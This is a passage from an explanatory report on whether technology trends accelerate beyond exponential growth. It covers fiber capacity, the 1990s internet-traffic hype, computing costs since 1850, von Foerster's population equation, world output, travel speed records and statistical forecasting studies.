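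The remaining room for growth is limited by a result that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. The greatest error-free bit rate of a channel depends on its bandwidth B and on the ratio of signal power S to noise power N. Light has two polarizations that can carry separate signals, so for a fiber

capacity = 2 × B × log₂(1 + S / N)

An amplifier band of 5 terahertz with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise could carry 67 terabits per second. Doubling the signal power would add only 15%. At high enough power, even that gain disappears, because intense light changes the fibre's refractive index and makes the signals distort one another. *Capacity Limits of Optical Fiber Networks* (2010) describes how to estimate the maximum capacity, often called the nonlinear Shannon limit.

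The latest commercial systems come close to that limit, according to Nokia. Engineers can still use more bands of wavelengths, and in 2024 researchers reached about 400 terabits per second this way, only four times the 2011 record. Engineers can also lay more fibres or put several light paths in each one, as *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010) anticipated. Networks could then keep growing after the capacity of a single path stops increasing, just as chipmakers added cores when single processors stopped getting much faster.

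*Fiber-optic transmission and networking* (2018), which reviews two decades of progress and looks two decades ahead, warns that such long extrapolations are very uncertain.

### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

While manufacturers were adding wavelengths, most of the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Traffic did grow that fast for about two years. Each December, Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated the traffic on US backbones, the internet's main long-distance links.

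| Period | Traffic in terabytes per month | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1.0 to 16.3 | 16-fold | 12 months |
| 1994 to 1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | 92-fold | 3.7 months |
| 1996 to 2000 | 1,500 to between 20,000 and 35,000 | 13- to 23-fold | 11 to 13 months |

The fast period coincides with a change in the data. The figures up to 1994 are precise counts from NSFNET, the government-funded backbone. NSFNET then gave way to commercial networks that published little, so the later figures are estimates, and there is no figure for 1995. Network engineers noticed the loss. When someone on an operators' mailing list asked how to check the claim that the internet doubled every year, Ferguson (1995) described the monthly NSFNET count as something engineers used to have.

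The acceleration was real, and not an artefact of NSFNET missing most of the traffic in 1994. If traffic had merely doubled each year until 1996, the total for December 1994 would have been 375 terabytes, and NSFNET would have carried only 4% of it. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that other backbones had carried only a small fraction. Even if NSFNET had carried just half, the doubling time would have been 4.3 months. The exact length of the acceleration is uncertain, but slides by CAIDA, an internet measurement group, suggest that such fast doubling lasted perhaps a few months.

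In those years, web browsers made the internet easier to use, web pages overtook file transfers as the largest source of traffic (in 1995), and online services such as AOL began to connect their existing customers. Each of these changes could happen only once, and after the new users had joined, traffic went back to doubling about once a year.

The claim that traffic was doubling faster continued to spread. In early 1998 John Sidgmore, the chief operating officer of the telecommunications company WorldCom, said that each year its internet revenue was about doubling and the bandwidth of its links was growing tenfold. Tenfold annual growth is a doubling every 110 days, so people may have confused the capacity of the links with the traffic on them. In April the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim, writing in its report *The Emerging Digital Economy* that traffic was doubling every 100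 days.

In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. Most of the industry continued to believe the faster rate until the end of 2000. There were always some links that seemed to confirm it, because traffic at certain exchange points, such as the one in London, was growing much faster than the total.

Simple arithmetic could have refuted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, NSFNET's traffic at the end of 1994 would have grown to 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of the 150 million American internet users would have had to receive about 5 megabits per second day and night, when many still connected by telephone modem.

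Investors and telephone companies acted on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko thought the belief in explosive traffic growth was perhaps the largest single cause of the boom in optical equipment. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown about 25,000-fold between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000. It grew at most 23-fold, so a network built for the claimed growth would have been more than 1,000 times too large.

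Telecommunications stocks crashed in 2000 when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded demand. Coffman and Odlyzko did not find the sudden drop in traffic growth that some analysts blamed for the crash. Traffic at Telstra, the largest Australian carrier, doubled almost exactly once a year from 1997 to 2000.

Their forecast that traffic would keep doubling every year for the rest of the decade was also too high. Traffic grew by close to 60% a year in the ten years to 2010, according to *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks*. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling optical fiber networks* gives the same typical rate for North America since the late 1990s, with reports from individual networks ranging from 20% to 90%. At 60% a year, traffic doubles about every 18 months and grows 110-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubles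 yearly.

Internet traffic is growing more slowly now. No one counts all of it, but Cloudflare, whose network serves millions of websites, measured growth of about 17% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, which would double traffic roughly every four years. Traffic inside large companies' data centers doesn't follow the same trend. Google's yearly growth ranged from 39% to 140% between 2008 and 2014, according to Kozlov's *Traffic Growth in Telecom Networks and Mega Datacenters* (2019).

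### Records, averages and totals

The figures for disks and fibres are mostly records or near-records, which describe the best products or experiments of their time. Records show a technical limit earlier than averages do, because if the best disks stop improving, the average disk in use still gets denser for years as people replace old drives. METR's time horizon trend is also based on the best AI models at each date.

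Records of drive capacity can hide a stall in disk density. The capacity of the largest disk drives doubled from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch, Tom's Hardware reported. Manufacturers had filled the drives with helium, which let them fit more disks inside.

Records also show little about ordinary use. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States from 45 to 90 megabits per second. Its press release reported afternoon usage above 80 megabits per second, which suggested that the new capacity had filled up within days. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily counts that traffic had risen by less than a third. Average weekday use of the busier direction fell from almost 60% of capacity before the upgrade to about 35% afterwards. Engineers needed the peak figure because they have to design for the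 busiest hours, but it was a poor guide to growth.

A total such as internet traffic depends on both technical progress and the number of users. It can grow faster without any new technical record when many people join at once, which explains a large part of the acceleration in 1995 and 1996.

In all three cases, growth sped up and then slowed again. Internet traffic growth returned to its earlier rate by 1997 and later fell below it. The doubling time of fiber capacity fell from about 29 months to 11, then rose to 36, which is close to the first figure given how rough the early estimates are. Disk density is the most striking case because its doubling time shrank twice in a row before it rose. A forecaster extending the trend in 2002 would have expected the next doubling to take less than a year, but it took more than three.

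## Computing, population and travel speed, from reconstructions over a century or more

Growth in disk density sped up for about a decade, then slowed. Computing power per dollar, world population, world output and travel speed grew at increasing rates over several generations, so they are stronger candidates for lasting superexponential growth, but none of their growth rates is still rising. The early figures are reconstructions, and for computing and world output they don't show whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps.

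### The cost of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of calculation since the mid-nineteenth century, when clerks did nearly all of it by hand. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He found prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. To calculate the cost of using each machine, he assumed 10% interest, 10% annual depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added estimated operating costs.

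The years before 1945 were the hardest to reconstruct because no published study had reliable data on them. Nordhaus and a colleague at Yale found 32 technologies from before 1940 in historical sources, but Nordhaus considered the price and speed data reasonably reliable for only 12. One source was a 1909 booklet from the manufacturer Burroughs, in which a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. A 1946 contest in Tokyo implied that an abacus champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person with a pencil, while Japanese licensing exams implied that abacus users with the lowest grade of license were only 10% faster. Estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three.

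Errors of that size can't explain the acceleration. The cost of a given amount of computing fell about fivefold between hand calculation and the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. If the later figure were three times too high, the true fall would be 15-fold, or one halving every 18 years over about 70 years. That is still much slower than after 1945, when the cost halved every year and a half.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
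|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The first rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most likely date for the break is 1944, according to a statistical test, though the neighboring years fit almost as well. Electronic machines were starting to replace mechanical ones at that time. The only other clear acceleration came in 1985. Between 1944 and 1985, the halving time doubled, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The cost of computing fell much faster after the war than before it, but its halving time did not shrink steadily.

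Changes in the measure of speed are another possible source of error. Nordhaus used addition times for the earliest machines, instructions per second for later ones and modern benchmarks for the most recent, and small errors in linking these measures could have added up. To check, a colleague had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

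This supports the total gain but not the rate in any one decade, because errors in different decades could have canceled out. Rates over short periods are especially unreliable. For the same 30 computers, released over 11 months, one benchmark showed performance per dollar doubling every 22 months and another showed it doubling every 35 months.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil saw a smooth acceleration in much the same history. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 well-known twentieth-century machines. He found that the number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000.

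Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, a pattern called double exponential growth. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit. Better computers also help engineers design the next ones, while spending on computing keeps rising. He fitted the formula

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

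The doubling time in this formula shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and just under 11 months in 2026. The curve is superexponential but not hyperbolic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree mainly about the years before World War II. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), supports a smoother acceleration. It reported that machines had become a thousand times as fast as hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, doubling in speed every four years. Their speed then rose a millionfold by 1980, doubling every two years. But Nordhaus found that the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

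Nordhaus went back to historical sources and marked the figures he could not verify, so his result deserves more weight than Kurzweil's, although a dozen machines with reliable figures is a small sample for almost a century. Kurzweil's choice of periods also makes the acceleration look smoother, because the three-year doubling time for his first period, 1910 to 1950, averages the slow decades before the war with the jump to electronic machines.

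### Price-performance since 2000

Kurzweil used his formula to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2023, which can now be checked. He first put that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and later at 10¹⁶, the value his formula gives for 2023.

*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the trend held through 2023. But by the post's own figures, an AMD graphics card delivered about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, which is 125 times less than the formula predicts. The gap is easy to miss on a graph that covers 21 powers of ten, where it takes up only about a tenth of the height.

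The comparison depends on which operations count. Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onward assumed the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. A commenter on the post put Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 at 661 trillion simple 8-bit operations per second. That is about 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, still 24 times below the prediction. Hardware in 2023 was therefore four to seven years behind Kurzweil's curve.

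The doubling time also stopped shrinking. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, combined benchmark scores with inflation-adjusted chip prices to extend Nordhaus's approach to 2022. Their yearly rates convert to these halving times for the cost of computation:

| Hardware | 2000 to 2005 | 2005 to 2015 | 2015 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, four benchmarks averaged | 19 months | 40 months | 257 months |
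| Processors, many whole-number tasks at once | 14 months | 33 months | 71 months |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | no data | 25 months | 44 months |

The 257-month figure exaggerates the slowdown because costs rose on one of the four benchmarks. The second row accounts for processors having several cores, and it still shows a fivefold increase in the halving time. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the dividing years in advance, so the exact turning points remain uncertain. They also built a combined index in which graphics chips made up half of all computing by 2022. On that index, the cost still halved only every 44 months after 2015.

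Chips made for AI have improved faster. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* shows average growth of 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Over a longer period the pace looks steady. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, a doubling about every 21 months. Kurzweil's formula requires a gain of nearly 800-fold over those nine years. The superexponential trend in the LessWrong post would bring a gain of about 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, compared with 16-fold at a growth rate of 49% a year.

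The cost of computing fell very slowly for almost a century, then halved about 41 times between 1945 and 2006, or once every 18 months on average. If the acceleration began in 1944 and ended with the fast decade after 1985, it lasted half a century, with a long slowdown in the middle, and cost halved about 32 times. Since then, AI chips have returned to roughly the average pace of 1945 to 1980, while general-purpose processors have improved more slowly than computers did in any decade after the war.

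### World population and the doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation for world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until 2026 halves. The first doubling after the year 1 takes about a thousand years, the next about 500 and the one after that about 250. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, five years for 2016 and six months for the end of 2025.

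Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect infinitely many people. Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* as saying that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but even the latest date in that range would put today's population above 30 billion.

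The team collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and left out any that seemed to copy others. The equation fitted these estimates well, with a typical difference of about 7%. The team calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

But the oldest estimates are very uncertain, because historians infer most of the world's population from a few partial censuses, tax records and guesses about farming. Later estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million, while the equation gives 95 million.

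A newer analysis by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, finds a much shorter hyperbolic period. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually became superexponential, but it followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Between 1700 and the early 1960s, the time left until 2030 fell from 330 years to 67, which corresponds to only 2.3 doublings of population on that curve. Such a short stretch is weak evidence for any particular curve, even when the fit is close.

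Population growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, soon after the 1960 paper, according to StatisticsTimes' *world population* (2025). The total population did not fall below the equation's projection until about 30 years later.

| Middle of the year | Equation, billions of people | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
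| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The delay arose because the actual population had risen above the equation's prediction. In 1963, when the growth rate peaked, the equation predicted growth of only 1.6% a year, so the gap was still widening. Population was still ahead in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the end of the acceleration three decades late, even though the doubling time had been lengthening since 1963.

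World population is growing by about 0.83% a year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections. At that rate it would double in 84 years. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the current total at 8.2 billion, slightly below the UN figure, and projects a later peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. In both projections, the population starts to fall before it doubles again.

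Population growth has therefore reverted to roughly its early twentieth-century pace and is still slowing. Before 1963, it accelerated for most of two thousand years, but the population doubled only three or four times in that period.

### Why more people meant faster growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration. Everyone can use an invention once someone has made it, so a population twice as large, with twice as many potential inventors, should improve its technology about twice as fast. Before modern times, better technology mostly let the land feed more people rather than making each person richer. A larger population therefore produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow faster. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the doomsday equation.

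Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BCE and found that growth rose roughly in proportion to population for most of history. That test shares the weakness of the old data, but his second test did not need exact numbers. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people meant more inventions, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by 1500.

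The ranking broadly matched. Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had simpler tools than mainland Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

This cycle failed at the step from better technology to more people. As incomes rose in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, families began to have fewer children, and the global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes. Kremer's model allows for this by having population growth rise with income in poor societies and fall with income in rich ones.

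Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The equation didn't, but the paper discussed how a society might deliberately hold its population steady. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate has since fallen by about that much. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population under control.

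### World output

Economic output could keep accelerating after population growth slows, because richer societies can spend more on research and machinery. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate in the model can rise as the economy grows, but random shocks also push output up or down. The effects of these shocks last, so a good century raises the starting point for the next one, whereas ordinary curve fitting treats each deviation as a separate error.

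Roodman's central estimate was that output would reach infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the modeled economy could collapse instead of exploding. Growth in recent decades was also slower than expected under the model.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show both the acceleration and the slowdown.

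| Period | Yearly growth of world output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | about 220 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2001 | 3.1% | 23 years |

Figures for earlier periods are much less reliable. Researchers estimate output for most of history by multiplying a rough population figure by a guess at income per person, usually close to subsistence. The output estimates therefore contain errors from both the population figures and the income guesses.

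Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that such data can't distinguish a steady acceleration from a few abrupt changes. The growth rate might have risen a little with every increase in the size of the economy, as Roodman's model assumes. Or it might have stayed roughly constant for thousands of years, then jumped with the spread of farming and again with industry. The two histories differ most in the ancient period, where the estimates are closest to guesses. The evidence for a steady acceleration is weak when the industrial era is excluded.

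Yakovenko gives Garfinkel some support by attributing the start of the hyperbolic period, around 1700, to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. But he gets that date by assuming that human history depended on six very unlikely steps, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

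Which history is right affects what to expect next. If growth speeds up steadily as the economy gets larger, the slowdown since 1973 departs from the normal pattern, and acceleration may resume. If there were only two or three jumps, they are too few to predict the date or size of another.

World output has so far settled into a new period of steady exponential growth. Since 1973 it has grown more slowly than in the postwar boom but faster than in any period before 1950. During the well-measured part of the acceleration, from 1820 to 1973, output doubled about four and a half times, although the acceleration was interrupted between 1913 and 1950.

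### Travel speed

Travel speed has much better early data, because engineers timed record attempts from the first railways onward. Before the 1820s, a galloping horse was the fastest way to travel on land. The table uses selected later records for vehicles carrying people.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed, km/h | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | Rocket, a steam locomotive | 48 | |
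| 1903 | German electric railcar | 210 | 35 years |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 rocket plane | 1,130 | 18 years |
| 1953 | Bell X-1A rocket plane | 2,600 | 5 years |
| 1961 | Vostok 1 spacecraft | 28,000 | 2 years |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 spacecraft | 39,900 | 16 years |

According to the science writer Damien Broderick, researchers at the US Air Force plotted a similar curve in 1953 and extended it. The extrapolation implied that vehicles could reach orbital speed within about four years and the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

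The forecast succeeded partly because the Cold War led the United States and the Soviet Union to fund large rockets, first for missiles and then for space travel. The shape of the curve is also partly due to physics. A spacecraft needs to travel at about 28,000 km/h to stay in a low orbit, so the record could not rise gradually through the speeds just below that. Yuri Gagarin's flight in Vostok 1 was about six times as fast as the previous record, set by the X-15 rocket plane a month earlier.

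The record then almost stopped rising. Apollo 10 set its record on the way back from the Moon, when Earth's gravity pulled it to nearly 40,000 km/h. Any crew returning from the Moon reaches about that speed, and none has gone much faster. Going faster still would be very expensive with chemical rockets, because

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

To double a rocket's gain in speed with the same engine, engineers would have to square the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without fuel. A ratio of 20 would have to become 400.

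The result would be different if uncrewed spacecraft were included. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024, but mostly by falling toward the Sun, so its speed reflects little progress in engines. Everyday travel speeds stopped rising even earlier than the records did. Today's airliners cruise no faster than the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and the supersonic Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

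Travel speed is the clearest case of reversion among the four. The acceleration lasted about 130 years and nine doublings, and by these milestones the doubling time shrank three times in a row, from 35 years to two. A forecaster extending the trend in 1961 would have expected the next doubling by about 1963, but no one has yet traveled twice as fast as Gagarin.

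## Statistical studies that compare many technologies

Several groups of researchers have compared many technologies, because the history of one quantity, such as world population or the cost of computing, cannot show whether its acceleration was typical. They found that information technology improved at an increasing rate over a century or more. They also found that most technologies improved at a fairly steady exponential rate over a few decades, with enough random variation to make some seem to accelerate by chance.

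### Six measures of information technology

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the strongest statistical evidence for superexponential growth. It uses six historical series that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Three measure bandwidth, calculations per second and storage per unit of volume, and the other three measure the cost of each. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, the bandwidth data from single cables to optical cables, and the computing data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

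Each series includes only record-setting machines, those that no earlier machine had matched, so researchers don't have to track every product. But a period without records adds no data points, so a slowdown near the end of a series is easy to miss.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale. Nagy and colleagues found that the points did not scatter randomly around these lines, so they fitted a more flexible curve:

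performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here t is time, α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes exponential growth. The doubling time lengthens if λ is positive, but if λ is negative it shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a finite date, so growth is hyperbolic.

The doubling time in this formula changes by λ × ln 2 years each year. With λ = −0.1, it shortens by 0.069 years, or 25 days, each year, so a doubling time of three years would reach zero in 43 years. Each doubling takes 2^λ times as long as the one before, or 0.93 times as long when λ = −0.1. A trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a λ of −0.15. Von Foerster's doomsday equation for world population has a λ of about −1.

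Nagy and colleagues also allowed for correlated errors. A machine that is ahead of the trend is often followed by others that are ahead of it, because engineers keep using the same technology for years. The researchers assumed that the correlation between two errors fades with the time between them:

correlation = exp(−years apart / ρ)

If ρ is five years, the correlation between errors is 0.82 when they are one year apart and 0.14 when they are ten years apart. An analyst who ignored these correlations would count one good decade as many separate pieces of evidence, and could mistake a run of good machines near the end of a series for an upward curve.

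Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth for each. The margins of error were too wide for them to usefully estimate when the curves would reach infinity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), which studies similar curves in the history of life, notes that such dates can shift substantially depending on which observation is chosen as the last.

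### A continuous curve or a single break

A series can depart from a steady exponential without accelerating continuously. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted two more curves: Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential with one break, whose date they let the computer choose. They compared the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

In this formula, k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the curve. A lower score is better. With 30 data points, each extra parameter adds ln 30 ≈ 3.4 to the score, so a curve with more parameters has to fit noticeably better to get a lower score. The steady exponential had four parameters, the hyperbolic curve and the double exponential had five each, and the curve with a break had six.

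The curve with one break scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, all except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The hyperbolic curve scored better than the double exponential in four. But the differences were too small to rank these three curves. The curves were close together over the years with data but diverged widely afterwards.

A separate test favored one break over a steady exponential in all six series. But it treated the break date as one more parameter, which understates how easily choosing the date freely can produce an apparent break. The result for λ does not have this problem, because the hyperbolic curve has no break date to choose.

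Nagy and colleagues doubted that the piecewise curve would forecast well, since a trend that had changed once could change again. They also did not interpret the fitted dates as technological revolutions, whereas Nordhaus had interpreted the break in computing costs around World War II as one. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray had split the same kind of history differently, into three periods of growth in computing performance per dollar, including a doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy's team that people can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments begin and end.

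The six series are therefore good evidence that information technology improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but much weaker evidence that its doubling times shrank continuously, since a single change of pace fits the data about as well.

### What happened after 2011

Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves described the past and might not predict the future. All six doubling times would have kept shrinking if the hyperbolic curves had continued, but disk density almost stopped growing for a decade, and optical fiber capacity kept doubling only about every 36 months. Switching to flash memory would not have restored the trend, because flash density has doubled only about every 29 months, compared with an average of 23 months for disks between 1956 and 2011.

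The evidence on computing power per dollar was mixed at first. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014 and found that the exponential trend had continued. Their figures imply growth of about 77% a year since 2000, or a doubling every 15 months. But the research group AI Impacts noted in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that the extended series seemed to include only ordinary processors and to drop sharply in its last few years. In AI Impacts' own data for the cheapest hardware, from about 2011 to 2017, performance per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 36 to 58 months.

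A commenter on the LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* found a milder slowdown in Wikipedia's list of hardware prices. Price-performance improved a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the eleven years to 2023, so its doubling time rose from 11 months to 16, then 20. AI Impacts considered an earlier version of this list dubious because many of its entries lacked sources, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

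Growth in memory chip capacity had begun to slow before the 2011 study appeared. According to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, the capacity of the standard memory chip (DRAM) quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months, for two decades. The doubling time rose to two years after 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010. Koh and Magee's data ended by 2006, too early to show most of these slowdowns.

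The curve with one break would probably have overestimated progress too, though by less. It projected only that growth would continue at its second rate, but disks and ordinary processors both improved more slowly than that.

### Forecasting with past data only

A curve can be tested more strictly by hindcasting, in which researchers choose a date in the past, fit the curve to earlier data only and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each series had between 10 and 39 years of data on both cost and production. They tested six formulas, and these two did best:

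Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

In its general form, Moore's law predicts that cost falls exponentially over time, while Wright's law predicts that it falls as cumulative production grows. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts.

The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production x grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls at the rate w × g under Wright's law, which is the same as Moore's law with m = w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

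Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if production growth speeds up. If solar panel production began to double twice as fast, for example, the cost of panels would eventually fall at twice its previous exponential rate under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. The 2013 database had too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth to show which law is right.

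Nagy's team also found that Nordhaus's formula, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted past data well but produced large, erratic forecasting errors, so they dropped it from the main comparison. The hyperbolic curves of 2011 could have the same weakness, because the team fitted them to past data without testing their forecasts.

The team saw a strong tendency toward constant exponential rates across the 62 technologies, but named information technology over long periods as an exception. These findings are compatible because a slow acceleration is hard to detect in a series that covers only a few decades.

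In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues reached a similar result by measuring performance instead of cost. An exponential trend over time fitted well in all 28 fields they studied, but fewer than half had an equally good relation between performance and the number of patents. Performance grew exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not.

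A metric can fit an exponential well even if its growth is accelerating. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the metric over the first ten doublings still explains 98% of the variation. One of Magee and colleagues' criteria for a good fit was that the line explain at least 70%.

### How far forecasts miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large forecasting errors usually are. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects, as in Roodman's model of world output. The typical forecasting error is then about

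K × √(τ + τ² / m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more as τ grows.

For solar panels, K is 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes has a typical error of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/5) = 0.82 on the natural log scale, or a factor of 2.3. With 33 yearly changes, the error falls to a factor of 1.7.

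Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the hindcast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. They could explain the difference by assuming that a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. For solar panels, with 33 yearly changes of data, allowing for this raises the ten-year error from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.1.

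Their other results suggest that lasting accelerations were uncommon. Forecasts improved as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, whereas a short recent window would have worked best if growth rates had often changed permanently. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies also tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although few series were long enough for this test.

Farmer and Lafond saw clear examples of trends breaking in their data but concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also noted that the long history of computing looks superexponential, so steady exponential growth may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

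Technologies that improved faster also had rates of improvement that varied more from year to year. K, which measures this variation, was 0.05 for Japanese beer, whose cost fell about 3% a year, but 0.32 for hard disks and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A short burst of progress is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration in a fast-moving field than in a slow one.

### Growth rates after a sudden jump

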